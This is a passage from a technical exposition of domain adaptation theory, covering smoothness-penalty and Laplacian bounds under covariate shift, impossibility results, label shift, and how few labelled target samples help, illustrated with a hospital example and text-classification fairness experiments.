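M(f)(x̃) = E_P[K(X, x̃) f(X)] / a(x̃)

This is an average of the source predictions, weighted by similarity. The analyst doesn't have to compute it, since M appears only in the proof. Because the penalty is quadratic in g, completing the square gives, for any g,

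R(f, g) = R(f, M(f)) + E_Q[a(X̃) (g(X̃) − M(f)(X̃))²]

The penalty is therefore strongly convex in the target predictions, with constant m_R equal to twice the smallest value of a. A second constant, L_R, limits how much the penalty's slope in the target predictions can change when the source predictions change. For this penalty, L_R can be set to twice the largest value of K.

### The bound and its proof

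Split the model's error in the target into three pieces:

f − f_0 = [f − M(f)] + [M(f) − M(f_0)] + [M(f_0) − f_0]

The first piece is the distance between the model's target predictions and the smoothest extension of its source predictions. Setting g = f in the identity above and dropping R(f, M(f)), which is never negative, gives

E_Q[(f − M(f))²] ≤ (2/m_R) R(f, f)

The same argument bounds the last piece by (2/m_R) R(f_0, f_0).

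For the middle piece, note that the slope of the penalty is zero at M(f) when the source predictions are f, and at M(f_0) when they are f_0. Changing the source predictions from f to f_0 changes the slope by at most L_R times their root mean squared distance in the source. Strong convexity makes the slope change by at least m_R times the distance moved in the target. Hence

√E_Q[(M(f) − M(f_0))²] ≤ (L_R/m_R) √source error

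Squaring the sum of the three pieces introduces a factor of 3, so

target error ≤ 3(L_R/m_R)² × source error + (6/m_R) [R(f, f) + R(f_0, f_0)]

For any other loss with curvature between m and L, the two-sided loss inequality turns this into

E_Q[ℓ(f, f_0)] ≤ 3(L/m)(L_R/m_R)² E_P[ℓ(f, f_0)] + (3L/m_R) [R(f, f) + R(f_0, f_0)]

Strong convexity thus enters twice, once for the penalty and once for the loss. For squared loss, only the penalty's curvature matters.

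The published proof by Mukherjee and colleagues omits the factor of 3 and the square on L_R/m_R, and one line uses the curvature of the loss instead of the curvature of the penalty. Their theorem also assumes a jointly strongly convex loss, which cannot exist, but the proof only requires the loss to be strongly convex in the prediction. Since the theorem does not specify its constants, the result still holds with the constants given here.

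Taking square roots avoids the factor of 3, as it did for the three-term bound:

√target error ≤ (L_R/m_R) √source error + √(2/m_R) [√R(f, f) + √R(f_0, f_0)]

### Which predictors the bound covers

The bound of Mukherjee and colleagues holds for any predictor f, including one trained without a penalty, because no step of the proof uses the fact that f minimises the penalised objective. The paper states that the bound applies only to this minimiser, whereas discrepancy bounds apply to every predictor in the class, and Mukherjee and colleagues see this as the reason their bound can be small when the class contains f_0. Their bound actually differs from a discrepancy bound because its shift term R(f, f) depends on the predictor, so it can be small for one model and large for another.

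Minimisation affects only the size of the right-hand side. If f_0 is in the class and the loss is squared, the source error of the trained predictor f plus λR(f, f) is at most λR(f_0, f_0), because f_0 was one of the candidates. The target error is then at most a constant times R(f_0, f_0), so it is zero if R(f_0, f_0) is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, which is positive for every pair of inputs, that requires f_0 to be constant.

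The bound can also be positive for a perfect predictor. When f = f_0, the target error is zero, but the right-hand side is (12/m_R) R(f_0, f_0) because the proof goes from f to its extrapolation and back.

The analyst can compute the constants and R(f, f) from inputs and predictions alone, and can use the source risk as a conservative substitute for the source error. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that no target outcomes appear on the right-hand side of the bound, but R(f_0, f_0) depends on the values of f_0 at the target inputs, which the analyst doesn't know. The analyst therefore has to assume a limit on R(f_0, f_0), just as a Wasserstein bound requires an assumed limit on the steepness of f_0.

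### The hidden overlap condition

The bound contains no density ratio, but it still requires overlap. If some target patients resemble no source patient, a is zero for them, so m_R is zero and the bound is infinite.

In the two-region example, let the similarity be 1 within a region and k between regions. A target patient in the rare region then has an average similarity of 0.1 + 0.9k to the source, so m_R = 0.2 + 1.8k. If f_0 is constant within each region and differs by Δ between them, R(f_0, f_0) = 0.5kΔ², because half of all source–target pairs come from different regions. Raising k improves the overlap but increases the penalty for any true difference between the regions.

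The ratio L_R/m_R overstates how much the extrapolation map can magnify an error. M takes averages, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

E_Q[M(f − f_0)²] ≤ E_P[ρ_K(X) (f(X) − f_0(X))²], where ρ_K(x) = E_Q[K(x, X̃)/a(X̃)]

The function ρ_K is a smoothed density ratio, and like ρ it has an average of 1 over the source. If B_K is its largest value, √B_K can replace L_R/m_R in the root form of the bound, and 3B_K can replace 3(L_R/m_R)² in the other form. The table compares the constants for the two regions.

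| Similarity k between regions | m_R | L_R/m_R | √B_K | 2R(f_0, f_0)/m_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 1.64 | 0.26Δ² |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.45Δ² |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5Δ² |

At k = 0, ρ_K equals the density ratio and B_K = B = 5. If the fixed model, with a source error of 0.013, is constant within each region, the root form gives 5 × 0.013 = 0.065, the same as the B bound. With the general constant of 10, it would give 1.3.

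Now suppose the analyst knows f_0 is the same in both regions and sets k = 1. If the model overpredicts by 0.1 in the common region and by 0.2 in the rare one, R(f, f) is 0.005 and the root form gives a bound of (0.114 + 0.071)² = 0.034, compared with a true target error of 0.025. If the model instead underpredicts by 0.2 in the rare region, its source and target errors are unchanged, but R(f, f) rises to 0.045 and the bound to 0.106.

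The two constants can differ far more than this. In the earlier pair, the target is uniform and the source has density 3x². If K is 1 for inputs within 0.1 of each other and 0 otherwise, a target patient at zero has an average similarity of 0.1³ = 0.001, so m_R = 0.002 and (L_R/m_R)² is a million. B_K is about 45, even though the density ratio is unbounded.

If f and f_0 both change by at most 1 per unit of distance, then each is within 0.1 of its own extrapolation, and the root target error is at most 0.2 plus 6.7 times the root source error. For a root source error of 0.01, this bound is 0.27, compared with 0.56 from the Wasserstein bound.

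m_R has the drawback of depending on the single worst-covered target input. With this kernel, a(x̃) is the source probability of a ball around x̃. The average of 1/a(x̃) over the target is the measure S(h) from *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022). Here S(h) is about 51, while 1/a(x̃) is 1,000 at the worst-covered input. Zamolodtchikov's transfer function is also an average over the target. For Pareto inputs, m_R is zero because patients far out in the tail resemble almost nobody in the source, but the transfer function can still be finite.

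Unless K is normalised, the penalty has least influence where source patients are scarce, which is often where it is most needed. One remedy is to divide K(x, x̃) by a(x̃), so that every target patient has the same total similarity to the source. Then m_R is 2 as long as a is positive everywhere, and M and B_K stay the same.

Petersen and colleagues prove a related result for a single population of inputs. As the sample grows and the kernel narrows, their unnormalised penalty converges to an average of the squared slope of f that gives extra weight to dense regions. With a normalised penalty, the average weights every individual equally.

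### When the penalty improves the predictor

A small bound is of little use if the penalty makes the model worse. The penalty can help when a misspecified model relies on an input that stands in for something the model can't represent. Suppose a laboratory reading u is low (−1), normal (0) or high (1), and the expected extra stay is one day if the reading is low or high and zero if it is normal, so f_0 = |u|. At each hospital, half of the patients have normal readings, a quarter have low readings and a quarter have high ones. The records also contain a billing code z, which is 0 or 1. At the source hospital, z equals |u| for 90% of patients at each reading level. At the target hospital, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the reading.

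The analyst fits a linear function of u and z. No multiple of u can represent |u|, so the model relies on the code. Let K be 1 for two patients with the same reading and 0 otherwise. Then R(f_0, f_0) = 0, B_K = 1 and m_R = ½. If c is the coefficient on the code, R(f, f) = 3c²/16. The table gives the results with unlimited data, and its last column gives the root form of the bound.

| λ | Coefficient on the code | Source error | Target error | Bound on target error |
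|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The penalty raises the source error and lowers the target error, and for large λ the bound is exact. Weighting by the density ratio would give the same final predictor, but it requires an estimate of the ratio, whereas the penalty requires knowing that the code is irrelevant once the reading is known. The largest density ratio is 5, so the B bound is 0.45 for the unpenalised model, tighter than 0.99, but 1.25 for the fully penalised one.

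If the similarities are wrong, the penalty increases the target error. Suppose f_0 is 0 in the common region and 1 in the rare one, and the model has one free value per region. With unlimited data and no penalty, the model learns f_0 exactly. With the penalty, at k = 0.1 and λ = 1, it predicts 0.04 in the common region and 0.68 in the rare one, and its target error is 0.052. The penalty also doesn't help with every misspecified class. If the class contains only constants, R(f, f) is zero for all of them, so the penalty leaves the fit unchanged, whereas weighting improves it.

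### The version for a given set of target patients

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound for the average loss on the n_Q target patients whose inputs the analyst already has. This is the transductive setting, in which new patients don't matter. The inputs of all N = n + n_Q patients form a graph whose edges carry their similarities. For a list v of predictions, one per patient, the penalty is

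R_n(v) = (1/N²) Σ K(x_i, x_j) (v_i − v_j)² = (2/N²) vᵀ(D − W)v

Here W is the matrix of similarities and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The matrix D − W is the graph Laplacian. (Mukherjee and colleagues leave out the 2 in the second expression; Petersen and colleagues have the identity right.)

This penalty also compares target patients with each other, so its extrapolation map differs from the population map. Each extrapolated value is a weighted average over all the patient's neighbours, including other target patients whose values are also unknown, and the map solves for all the unknown values at once.

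Suppose three target patients form a chain between two source patients with predictions 0 and 1, and each patient resembles only its neighbours in the chain. The extrapolated values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The population map, which averages over source patients alone, would give the outer two 0 and 1 and leave the middle one without a value, because it resembles no source patient. The graph version therefore needs less overlap, since each target patient only has to be connected to the source through a chain of similar patients.

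A long chain of similar patients ties target predictions only weakly to the source data, though. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the penalty is strongly convex in the target predictions whenever the graph is connected, because the target block of the Laplacian then has a positive smallest eigenvalue. But that eigenvalue can be tiny, such as 0.00024 for a chain of 100 target patients with a source patient at one end and similarities of 1 between neighbours. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (2009) has a similar weakness in its bound for regression on a single graph. The bound assumes a connected graph and depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the whole Laplacian, which is about 0.001 for this chain.

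*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) applies the same idea to classification by penalising classifiers whose predicted label changes within a small neighbourhood. It replaces connectedness with expansion, a stronger condition that roughly requires each source group and its target counterpart to be close together and regularly shaped. It also requires that the true labels rarely change within a neighbourhood.

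The transductive theorem has the same form as the population bound:

average target loss ≤ α [average source loss + λR_n(f)] + βR_n(f_0)

where the losses compare f with f_0. The published α grows with n/n_Q, so with 10,000 source patients and 1,000 target patients it is between 5.5 and 10 times as large as with equal samples, if the other constants stay the same. Much of this comes from the proof. Extrapolated values are weighted averages of source values, so if the model is within 0.1 of f_0 for every source patient, the extrapolations of f and f_0 are within 0.1 of each other for every target patient, whatever the sample sizes.

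Neither version is a full finite-sample guarantee. The transductive bound depends on the distance to f_0 on the source sample, which the analyst can't observe because outcomes are noisy, and the population bound assumes unlimited data. Mukherjee and colleagues connect the two bounds by assuming that the sample penalty converges to the population penalty. But the graph penalty converges to a mixture that includes source–source and target–target pairs, which differs from the population penalty.

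Pseudo-labelling, which Wang used for kernel ridge regression, does account for sampling error. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) covers kernel versions of generalised linear models, such as logistic and Poisson regression, and its guarantee also depends on an effective sample size. The theory assumes upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss over a bounded range of predictions.

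### The version without target data

Sometimes the analyst has no target inputs at all and wants protection against every target near the source. Mukherjee and colleagues handle this case with a worst-case penalty. Let T be a rule that moves each source input to a new place, with a mean distance of at most ε. The penalty is

R_ε(f) = max over T of E_P[(f(X) − f(T(X)))²]

It closely resembles the regulariser that Yurochkin (2020), in *SenSeI*, designed to make models treat similar individuals alike. For every target distribution that such a rule can produce from the source,

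target error ≤ 4 [source error + R_ε(f) + R_ε(f_0)]

The published proof uses an extrapolation map for each T, but a shorter argument works and improves the 4 to a 3. Write the error at the new place as

f(T(X)) − f_0(T(X)) = [f(T(X)) − f(X)] + [f(X) − f_0(X)] + [f_0(X) − f_0(T(X))]

then square and average. No strong convexity is necessary, and once again f can be any predictor. The transport rule pairs each source input with a target input, so this version needs no overlap.

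Covering so many targets makes the bound looser. Because ε limits only the mean distance, T can move a few patients a long way. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most Λ per unit of distance, R_ε(f) can be as large as Λε. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, T could move a tenth of the patients by a full unit, giving R_ε(f) = 0.1. If f_0 is equally steep and the root source error is 0.1, the root target error is at most 0.1 + 2√0.1 ≈ 0.73. For a known target in which every patient has moved by 0.1, the Wasserstein bound is 0.3.

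### Experiments

The theory is mainly about regression, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on two text classification tasks. In Bios, the model predicts a person's occupation from a biography, and the measure of transfer is the model's accuracy on the gender it classifies less accurately in each occupation, averaged over occupations. In Toxicity, the model identifies toxic comments, and the measure is the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments that the model labels as harmless), averaged over groups that are common targets of harassment. They defined these groups either by human annotation or by identity words in the comment. They also used balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over classes, to check whether a method damages ordinary performance.

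The Laplacian method, GLIF, uses unlabelled target inputs, unlike SenSeI and two other fairness methods, SenSR and CLP. The bounds cover only the types of penalty used in GLIF and SenSeI. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs. GLIF's results on Toxicity had standard deviations of 7 to 10 points, while no other standard deviation exceeded 2.3 points.

| Method | Bios: balanced accuracy | Bios: worse gender | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: true negatives, annotated groups | Toxicity: true negatives, identity words |
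|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.2 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| GLIF | 84.6 | 77.6 | 70.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| SenSeI | 84.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| SenSR | 84.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| CLP | 84.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the fairness methods consistently improve transfer. On Bios, the three methods that use no target data did improve it, but GLIF was slightly worse than the baseline.

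On Toxicity, the true negative rate is a poor measure by itself, because a model that labels every comment as harmless scores 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true negative rate and the share of toxic comments that the model catches. GLIF's balanced accuracy fell by 10 points while its true negative rate for annotated groups rose by 8. If its overall true negative rate rose by a similar amount, the share of toxic comments it caught fell by about 28 points. The same calculation for SenSeI gives a fall of about 7 points, so part of its gain may also come from labelling fewer comments as toxic.

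GLIF's poor accuracy on Toxicity is hard to explain, because when Petersen and colleagues had earlier tested it on the same task, its balanced accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. On Bios, they found that swapping names and pronouns left 98.6% of predictions unchanged with GLIF, up from 94.2% without it, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. So GLIF makes predictions smoother, but it did not improve accuracy for the worse-served gender in the later Bios experiment.

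GLIF also differs from the training objective in the theory. It takes the outputs ŷ_i of a finished model and replaces them with values v_i that satisfy

v_i = (ŷ_i + λ Σ K(x_i, x_j) v_j) / (1 + λ Σ K(x_i, x_j))

where the sums run over the other individuals in the graph. Each new output is a compromise between the old one and the outputs for similar individuals. The formula contains no outcomes, so if the original model is wrong about a whole group of similar people, smoothing within the group can't correct it. SenSeI applies its penalty during training, when the labels can still influence the fit, and its gain of 2.3 points on Bios, with no loss of balanced accuracy, is the clearest support in these experiments for smoothness penalties.

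## When the mean function differs between the domains

Most of the guarantees so far assume covariate shift. If f_s and f_t differ, the bound needs a further term for the distance between them. More source data does not reduce this term, and its size cannot be determined from unlabelled target data.

### The simplest bound

Suppose that the density ratio never exceeds B. Splitting f − f_t at f_s, as in the crude three-term bound, and then applying the B bound to the first piece gives

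target error ≤ 2B × source error + 2E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]

The root form avoids the factors of 2:

√target error ≤ √(B × source error) + √E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]

In the two-region example, suppose that the target hospital keeps patients in the rare region longer, so that f_t is 0.3 above f_s there and equal to it in the common region. The mismatch, averaged over the target, is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. The fixed model is 0.1 away from f_s in the common region and 0.2 away in the rare one. If it underpredicts in the rare region, it is 0.5 away from f_t there, and

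target error = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13

If the model overpredicts instead, it is only 0.1 away from f_t, and its target error is 0.01. That is lower than its error of 0.025 under covariate shift, so a change in the mean function can also reduce a model's error by chance.

The triangle inequality gives a bound close to the worst case. The model's mean squared distance from f_s over the target is 0.025, so the bound is (0.158 + 0.212)² = 0.137. An analyst who knows only that B is 5 must replace 0.025 with 5 × 0.013 = 0.065, which raises the bound to 0.218.

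### Averaging the mismatch over the source

Averaged over the source, the same mismatch is only 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, because few source patients are in the rare region. Theorem E.1 of Mukherjee and colleagues, which extends their smoothness-penalty bound to different mean functions, seems to let the analyst use this smaller number. For constants C_1 and C_2,

E_Q[ℓ(f, f_t)] ≤ C_1 [E_P[ℓ(f, f_s)] + λR(f, f)] + C_2 min{R(f_t, f_t) + E_P[(f_s − f_t)²], R(f_s, f_s) + E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]}

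The minimum has two options because the proof can take its two steps in either order. Extrapolating f_s to the target and then replacing it with f_t adds the mismatch under Q to the bound. Replacing f_s with f_t in the source and then extrapolating f_t adds the mismatch under P instead.

The second route has two less obvious drawbacks. Extrapolation can magnify the source mismatch by up to the factor B_K from the previous section, and this factor is hidden in C_2. The route also requires f_t, rather than f_s, to be smooth.

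Suppose f_s has the same value in both regions. If the similarity k between regions is 0, then B_K is 5 and the magnified mismatch is 5 × 0.009 = 0.045, which equals the mismatch under Q. If k is 1, then B_K is 1 and the mismatch stays at 0.009, but the term 2R(f_t, f_t)/m_R now penalises the jump in f_t as non-smooth and equals 0.045.

The source average does help when the irregularity is in the source function. Suppose that f_t is the same in both regions, and f_s is 0.3 lower in the rare one because of some local practice at the first hospital. With k = 1, the second route adds only 0.009 to the bound, while the first adds 0.045 for the mismatch and another 0.045 for the roughness of f_s. To use this, the analyst has to know that f_t is the smooth function.

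### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Let g_1 and g_2 be two possible target mean functions that are both compatible with everything the analyst can observe. Since the data contain no target outcomes, a method must produce the same predictor f (or the same distribution of predictors, if the sample is random) whichever of them is true. For any f,

E_Q[(g_1 − g_2)²] ≤ 2E_Q[(f − g_1)²] + 2E_Q[(f − g_2)²]

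The average of the two errors on the right is therefore at least a quarter of the left-hand side, and so is the larger one. Taking expectations over the data gives the same lower bound on the expected error, for any sample size and any method. Predicting halfway between g_1 and g_2 attains this bound.

If the shift in the rare region could be 0.3 upwards or 0.3 downwards, the squared distance between the two candidate target functions is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18, and every method has an error of at least a quarter of that, 0.045, on one of them. More generally, suppose the analyst knows only that the mismatch under Q is at most Δ². The target function could then be f_s + u or f_s − u, where E_Q[u²] = Δ², and by the same argument every method has an error of at least Δ² on one of them. Predicting f_s has an error of at most Δ². So without further assumptions, the analyst can do no better in the worst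 case than to learn the source function well and accept the mismatch.

An analyst may consider some candidates for f_t more likely than others. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach to classification and proves that the uncertainty about target labels remaining after the data are seen sets a lower limit on any learner's risk. For squared loss, the corresponding limit is the remaining variance of f_t(x), averaged over the target. If the shift of 0.3 is upwards with probability 0.9 and downwards otherwise, the best prediction in the rare region is f_s + 0.24, and the expected target error is 0.016 instead of 0.045.

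### Impossibility under covariate shift

Assuming covariate shift removes the ambiguity only at inputs that the source covers. Suppose every source patient has an odd age, every target patient has an even age, and all source outcomes are 0. The target outcomes could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift would hold either way because no age occurs in both domains. The squared distance between these two possibilities is 1, so every method has a squared error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

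In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use constructions of this kind to test three common assumptions for classification: covariate shift, a small discrepancy between the input distributions, and a small joint error. They prove that covariate shift and either one of the other two do not guarantee a low target error. For any method and any sample sizes, some problem satisfies both assumptions but gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

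The age example, using classifiers that switch labels at some threshold, shows why covariate shift and a small discrepancy are not enough. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval of ages, and any interval contains nearly the same share of the odd ages as of the even ages, so the discrepancy is tiny. But if the target labels are all 1, no threshold predicts well in both domains, and the joint error is close to 1.

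Ben-David and colleagues construct an example with covariate shift and a small joint error. They place the target inputs in a short interval that holds only a fraction ε of the source, where source and target inputs alternate like the odd and even ages. Whichever label the target inputs have, some threshold classifier classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies at most 2ε of the source. The joint error is therefore small, but the discrepancy is close to 1 and the source data don't determine which classifier to choose.

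The discrepancy bound for classification shows that the remaining pair, a small discrepancy and a small joint error, does suffice. Assuming covariate shift as well does not help in the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon does not depend on gaps in the source. It persists when the missing inputs are given a very small source probability, in which case the density ratio exists but is very large.

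They also show that reweighting can help in one problem and harm in another when the observable data are identical. The same can happen in the misspecified two-region regression example, where weighting moved the fitted constant from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowered the target error under covariate shift. If the target function is instead 0 in both regions, the same weights raise the target error from 0.01 to 0.25.

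### Hard problems with good overlap

Even a small density ratio does not always rescue the analyst. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that under covariate shift the necessary sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. Let N be the number of possible inputs, and suppose that each is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, so B is at most 2. Suppose too that a very simple known class contains a perfect classifier for the target. No method can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ on all such problems if the two samples together contain fewer than

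√((1 − 2(ε + δ))N)

inputs. With 40 yes-no items in each record, N is about 1.1 × 10¹². For ε = δ = 0.1, the analyst needs at least 810,000 patients.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are N possible records, half with outcome 1 and half with outcome 0, with no pattern. Source patients are spread evenly over all the records, and target patients over only one of the halves. The correct target prediction is a constant, 0 or 1, and the analyst can find out which only from a target record that also appears in the source, where its outcome is known. Two samples of size n share about n²/N records, so n has to be of order √N to expect a shared record.

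A few labelled source patients are enough if the target sample is large enough to include some of their records. Ben-David and Urner likewise found that most of the data can be unlabelled target inputs, and that the usual number of source labels is then enough.

This case is difficult because the class fits the target perfectly but the source badly. If a small class contains f_0, the B bound applies, and a method that learns the source also learns the target without target data.

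Smoothness is another condition that restores learning. It rules out the second candidate in the age example, where neighbouring ages would have opposite outcomes. Ben-David gives a guarantee for predicting each target label by the label of the nearest source input, with d inputs between 0 and 1:

expected target error ≤ 2 × lowest possible target error + φ(Λ) + 4Λ(√d/C) n^(−1/(d+1))

C is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a collection of regions, and φ(Λ) is an upper bound on the share of data points at which the probability of a positive label changes by more than Λ per unit of distance. The true labels can therefore change abruptly if few patients are near the boundary. For Λ = 1, C = 1/5 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.2 with one input variable and 27 with ten, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few input variables.

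### A stated limit on the mismatch

If the analyst is willing to assume a limit on how far f_t can be from f_s, robust training chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case target error within that limit. Suppose the limit is E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²] ≤ Δ². The worst f_t lies directly beyond f_s as seen from f, so

worst-case target error = (√E_Q[(f − f_s)²] + Δ)²

The f that minimises this also minimises E_Q[(f − f_s)²]. With infinite data, robust training therefore gives the same predictor as importance weighting, and the limit affects only the guarantee.

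A limit on the difference between the mean functions can change the predictor if it varies between patients. Suppose that f_s is 0 in the common region and 0.5 in the rare one, and that the class contains only constants. The target function may differ from f_s by up to 0.3 in the rare region but must equal it in the common one. Importance weighting predicts 0.25, with a worst-case target error of 0.183. Robust training predicts 0.4, which reduces the worst-case error to 0.16. If the mean function has not changed, however, robust training has an error of 0.085, compared with 0.063 for importance weighting.

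Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, limit the shift in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. They take the worst case over all distributions close to both the source and a reference that combines the target's input distribution with the source's distribution of outcomes given inputs. If the target is one of these distributions, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the target risk. They acknowledge that the analyst cannot verify this condition without target labels. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, their method leads to the weights ρ^γ from the discussion of reweighting.

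If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² in both domains, the divergence of the target from the reference is E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]/(2σ²), and the radius must be at least this large for the ball to contain the target. A mismatch of 0.045 with a noise variance of 0.02 requires a radius of 1.125. But a ball of that radius around the reference also contains distributions concentrated on any third of the patients, such as the third for whom the model does worst. Requiring closeness to the source excludes some of these distributions, but the bound may still be much larger than the assumed change in the mean function justifies.

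### A shift in the outcome distribution alone

Under label shift, the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays the same. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call this assumption reasonable when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The mean function usually changes, but the analyst can work out how.

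Let w(y) be the ratio of the target to the source density of the outcome. The joint density in the target is then w(y) times the one in the source, which gives two formulas:

ρ(x) = E_P[w(Y) | X = x]

f_t(x) = E_P[w(Y) Y | X = x] / E_P[w(Y) | X = x]

The left side of the first formula depends only on inputs, so the analyst can solve that formula for w and substitute the result into the second.

In one example, a yes-no outcome occurs in 10% of source patients, and in both domains a warning sign appears in 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of those without it. Half of the target patients have the sign, so the share π with the outcome satisfies 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5, which gives π = 50%. The probability of the outcome given the sign is 0.31 in the source and 0.80 in the target. Without the sign, it is 0.03 in the source and 0.20 in the target. Using f_s would give a target error of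 0.136, all of which the correction removes.

This works only if the sign is informative. An error of 0.01 in the estimated share of target patients with the sign causes an error of 0.017 in π. If the sign appeared in 50% of patients with the outcome and 45% of the others, the same error would cause an error of 0.2 in π.

Continuous outcomes make the problem harder because the analyst has to recover a whole function w from averages of it. An earlier method by Lee, Ma and Zhao avoids estimating w by starting from a guess. Even if the guess is wrong, the method gives consistent estimates of target quantities such as the average outcome, but a poor guess can make these estimates very imprecise. In the newer paper, Lee and colleagues use that method to estimate w, then run it again with this better w in place of the guess. In large samples, the final estimates are as precise as possible under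 the label-shift assumption. If the assumption is false, the correction can move predictions in the wrong direction.

### A known causal mechanism

Causal knowledge can be used to identify inputs whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across domains. Suppose a cause C has variance 1, the outcome Y is C plus noise with variance 1, and a measurement S is Y plus further noise with variance 1 in the source. In the target, S is −Y plus noise, perhaps because the device there records with the opposite sign. The best source predictor is (C + S)/2, which has a risk of 0.5 in the source and 3.5 in the target. Predicting Y with C alone has a risk of 1 in both domains.

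Javidian's model, which used only the outcome's Markov blanket, avoided the same failure in the simulation with proxies that change sign. The blanket in that simulation contained only causes, but in general it also includes the outcome's effects, such as S in the example above. Using it is therefore safe only if those effects arise in the same way in both domains. Javidian also describes a version that uses only the direct causes. Both versions require knowing how the variables relate to the outcome, and that knowledge has to come from outside the target data.

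### What a few target labels buy

Target outcomes are most useful when the difference between f_s and f_t is simple. In the two-region example, suppose f_s is known and f_t differs from it by an unknown constant in each region. With ten labelled target patients in each region and a noise variance of 0.02, the average residual in each region estimates that constant with a variance of 0.002. Correcting f_s with these estimates reduces the expected target error from 0.045 to 0.002.

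For a less structured difference, the analyst has to decide how much to trust the source. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar illustrate this with the estimation of a single mean. Let v_s and v_t be the variances of the source and target sample means, and let Δ be the largest possible difference between the true means. The best weight on the target sample is

(v_s + Δ²) / (v_t + v_s + Δ²)

With an outcome variance of 1, Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 source patients, a sample of 100 target patients gets a weight of 0.50. The worst-case squared error is then 0.005, half of what either sample would give alone. The weight falls to 0.09 with ten target patients and rises to 0.99 with 10,000, where the source data have little effect on the estimate.

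Research on posterior drift studies the same question for whole functions, usually with the same input distribution in both domains. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) analyses the minimax risk and proposes a method that adapts to the data. A simple two-step method illustrates what determines the rate. It fits f_s to the source data, then fits the difference f_t − f_s to the residuals of the n_t labelled target patients. The table assumes Lipschitz functions of one input and gives values for n = 10,000 and n_t = 100, ignoring constants.

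| Assumption about f_t − f_s | Order of the target error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond smoothness | n_t^(−2/3) | 0.046 |
| Mean square at most 0.02 | n^(−2/3) + 0.02 | 0.022 |
| Constant | n^(−2/3) + 1/n_t | 0.012 |
| Zero | (n + n_t)^(−2/3) | 0.0021 |

In the first row, the source data do not improve the rate. In the second row, ignoring the target labels works best until n_t exceeds about 350, where n_t^(−2/3) drops below 0.02.

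Another option is to pool the two samples. Feng and Tian bound the error of a predictor that minimises α times the target loss plus 1 − α times the source loss. For squared loss, their bound multiplies the mismatch by 6(1 − α), which is conservative. With unlimited data and a class that can represent any function, the fitted predictor is αf_t + (1 − α)f_s, and its target error is only (1 − α)² times the mismatch. At α = ½, the factor is 3 in the bound and ¼ in this ideal case.

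Since the mismatch is unknown, the analyst needs a way to choose α. For classification, Feng and Tian use the target labels to estimate the discrepancy plus the joint error. They pool the samples if this sum is small and otherwise train on the target alone. For a class with complexity V (its VC dimension), the excess target error is then of order

√(V/(n + n_t)) + min(discrepancy + joint error, √(V/n_t))

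With V = 10 and the same sample sizes, target data alone give 0.32. If the discrepancy and joint error sum to 0.05, the adaptive method gives 0.08. If they sum to 1, it gives 0.35, so a misleading source does little harm.

Classification can also tolerate large differences in the mean function, as long as f_s and f_t are on the same side of ½ at every input. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) establishes the minimax rate under posterior drift. Feng and Tian describe its measure of similarity as an exponent γ for which |f_s(x) − ½| is at least a constant times |f_t(x) − ½|^γ. A larger γ allows a weaker signal in the source.

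A short calculation compares the information in source and target labels. Suppose f_t has smoothness s and is about h^s away from ½ in a neighbourhood of radius h. This difference can be detected from target data if n_t h^(2s+d) is about 1. The signal in the source may be only h^(γs), so detecting it from source data requires n h^(2γs+d) to be about 1. Hence n source labels are as informative as about n^((2s+d)/(2γs+d)) target labels. With s = d = 1, 10,000 source labels are as informative as 10,000 target labels if γ = 1, and about 250 if γ = 2.

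## Testing the assumptions and the bounds on data

Without target outcomes, an analyst can test only some of the assumptions behind these bounds. The two samples of inputs show how far the domains overlap, and the source outcomes show how well the function class fits the source. None of these data can show whether the mean function has changed.

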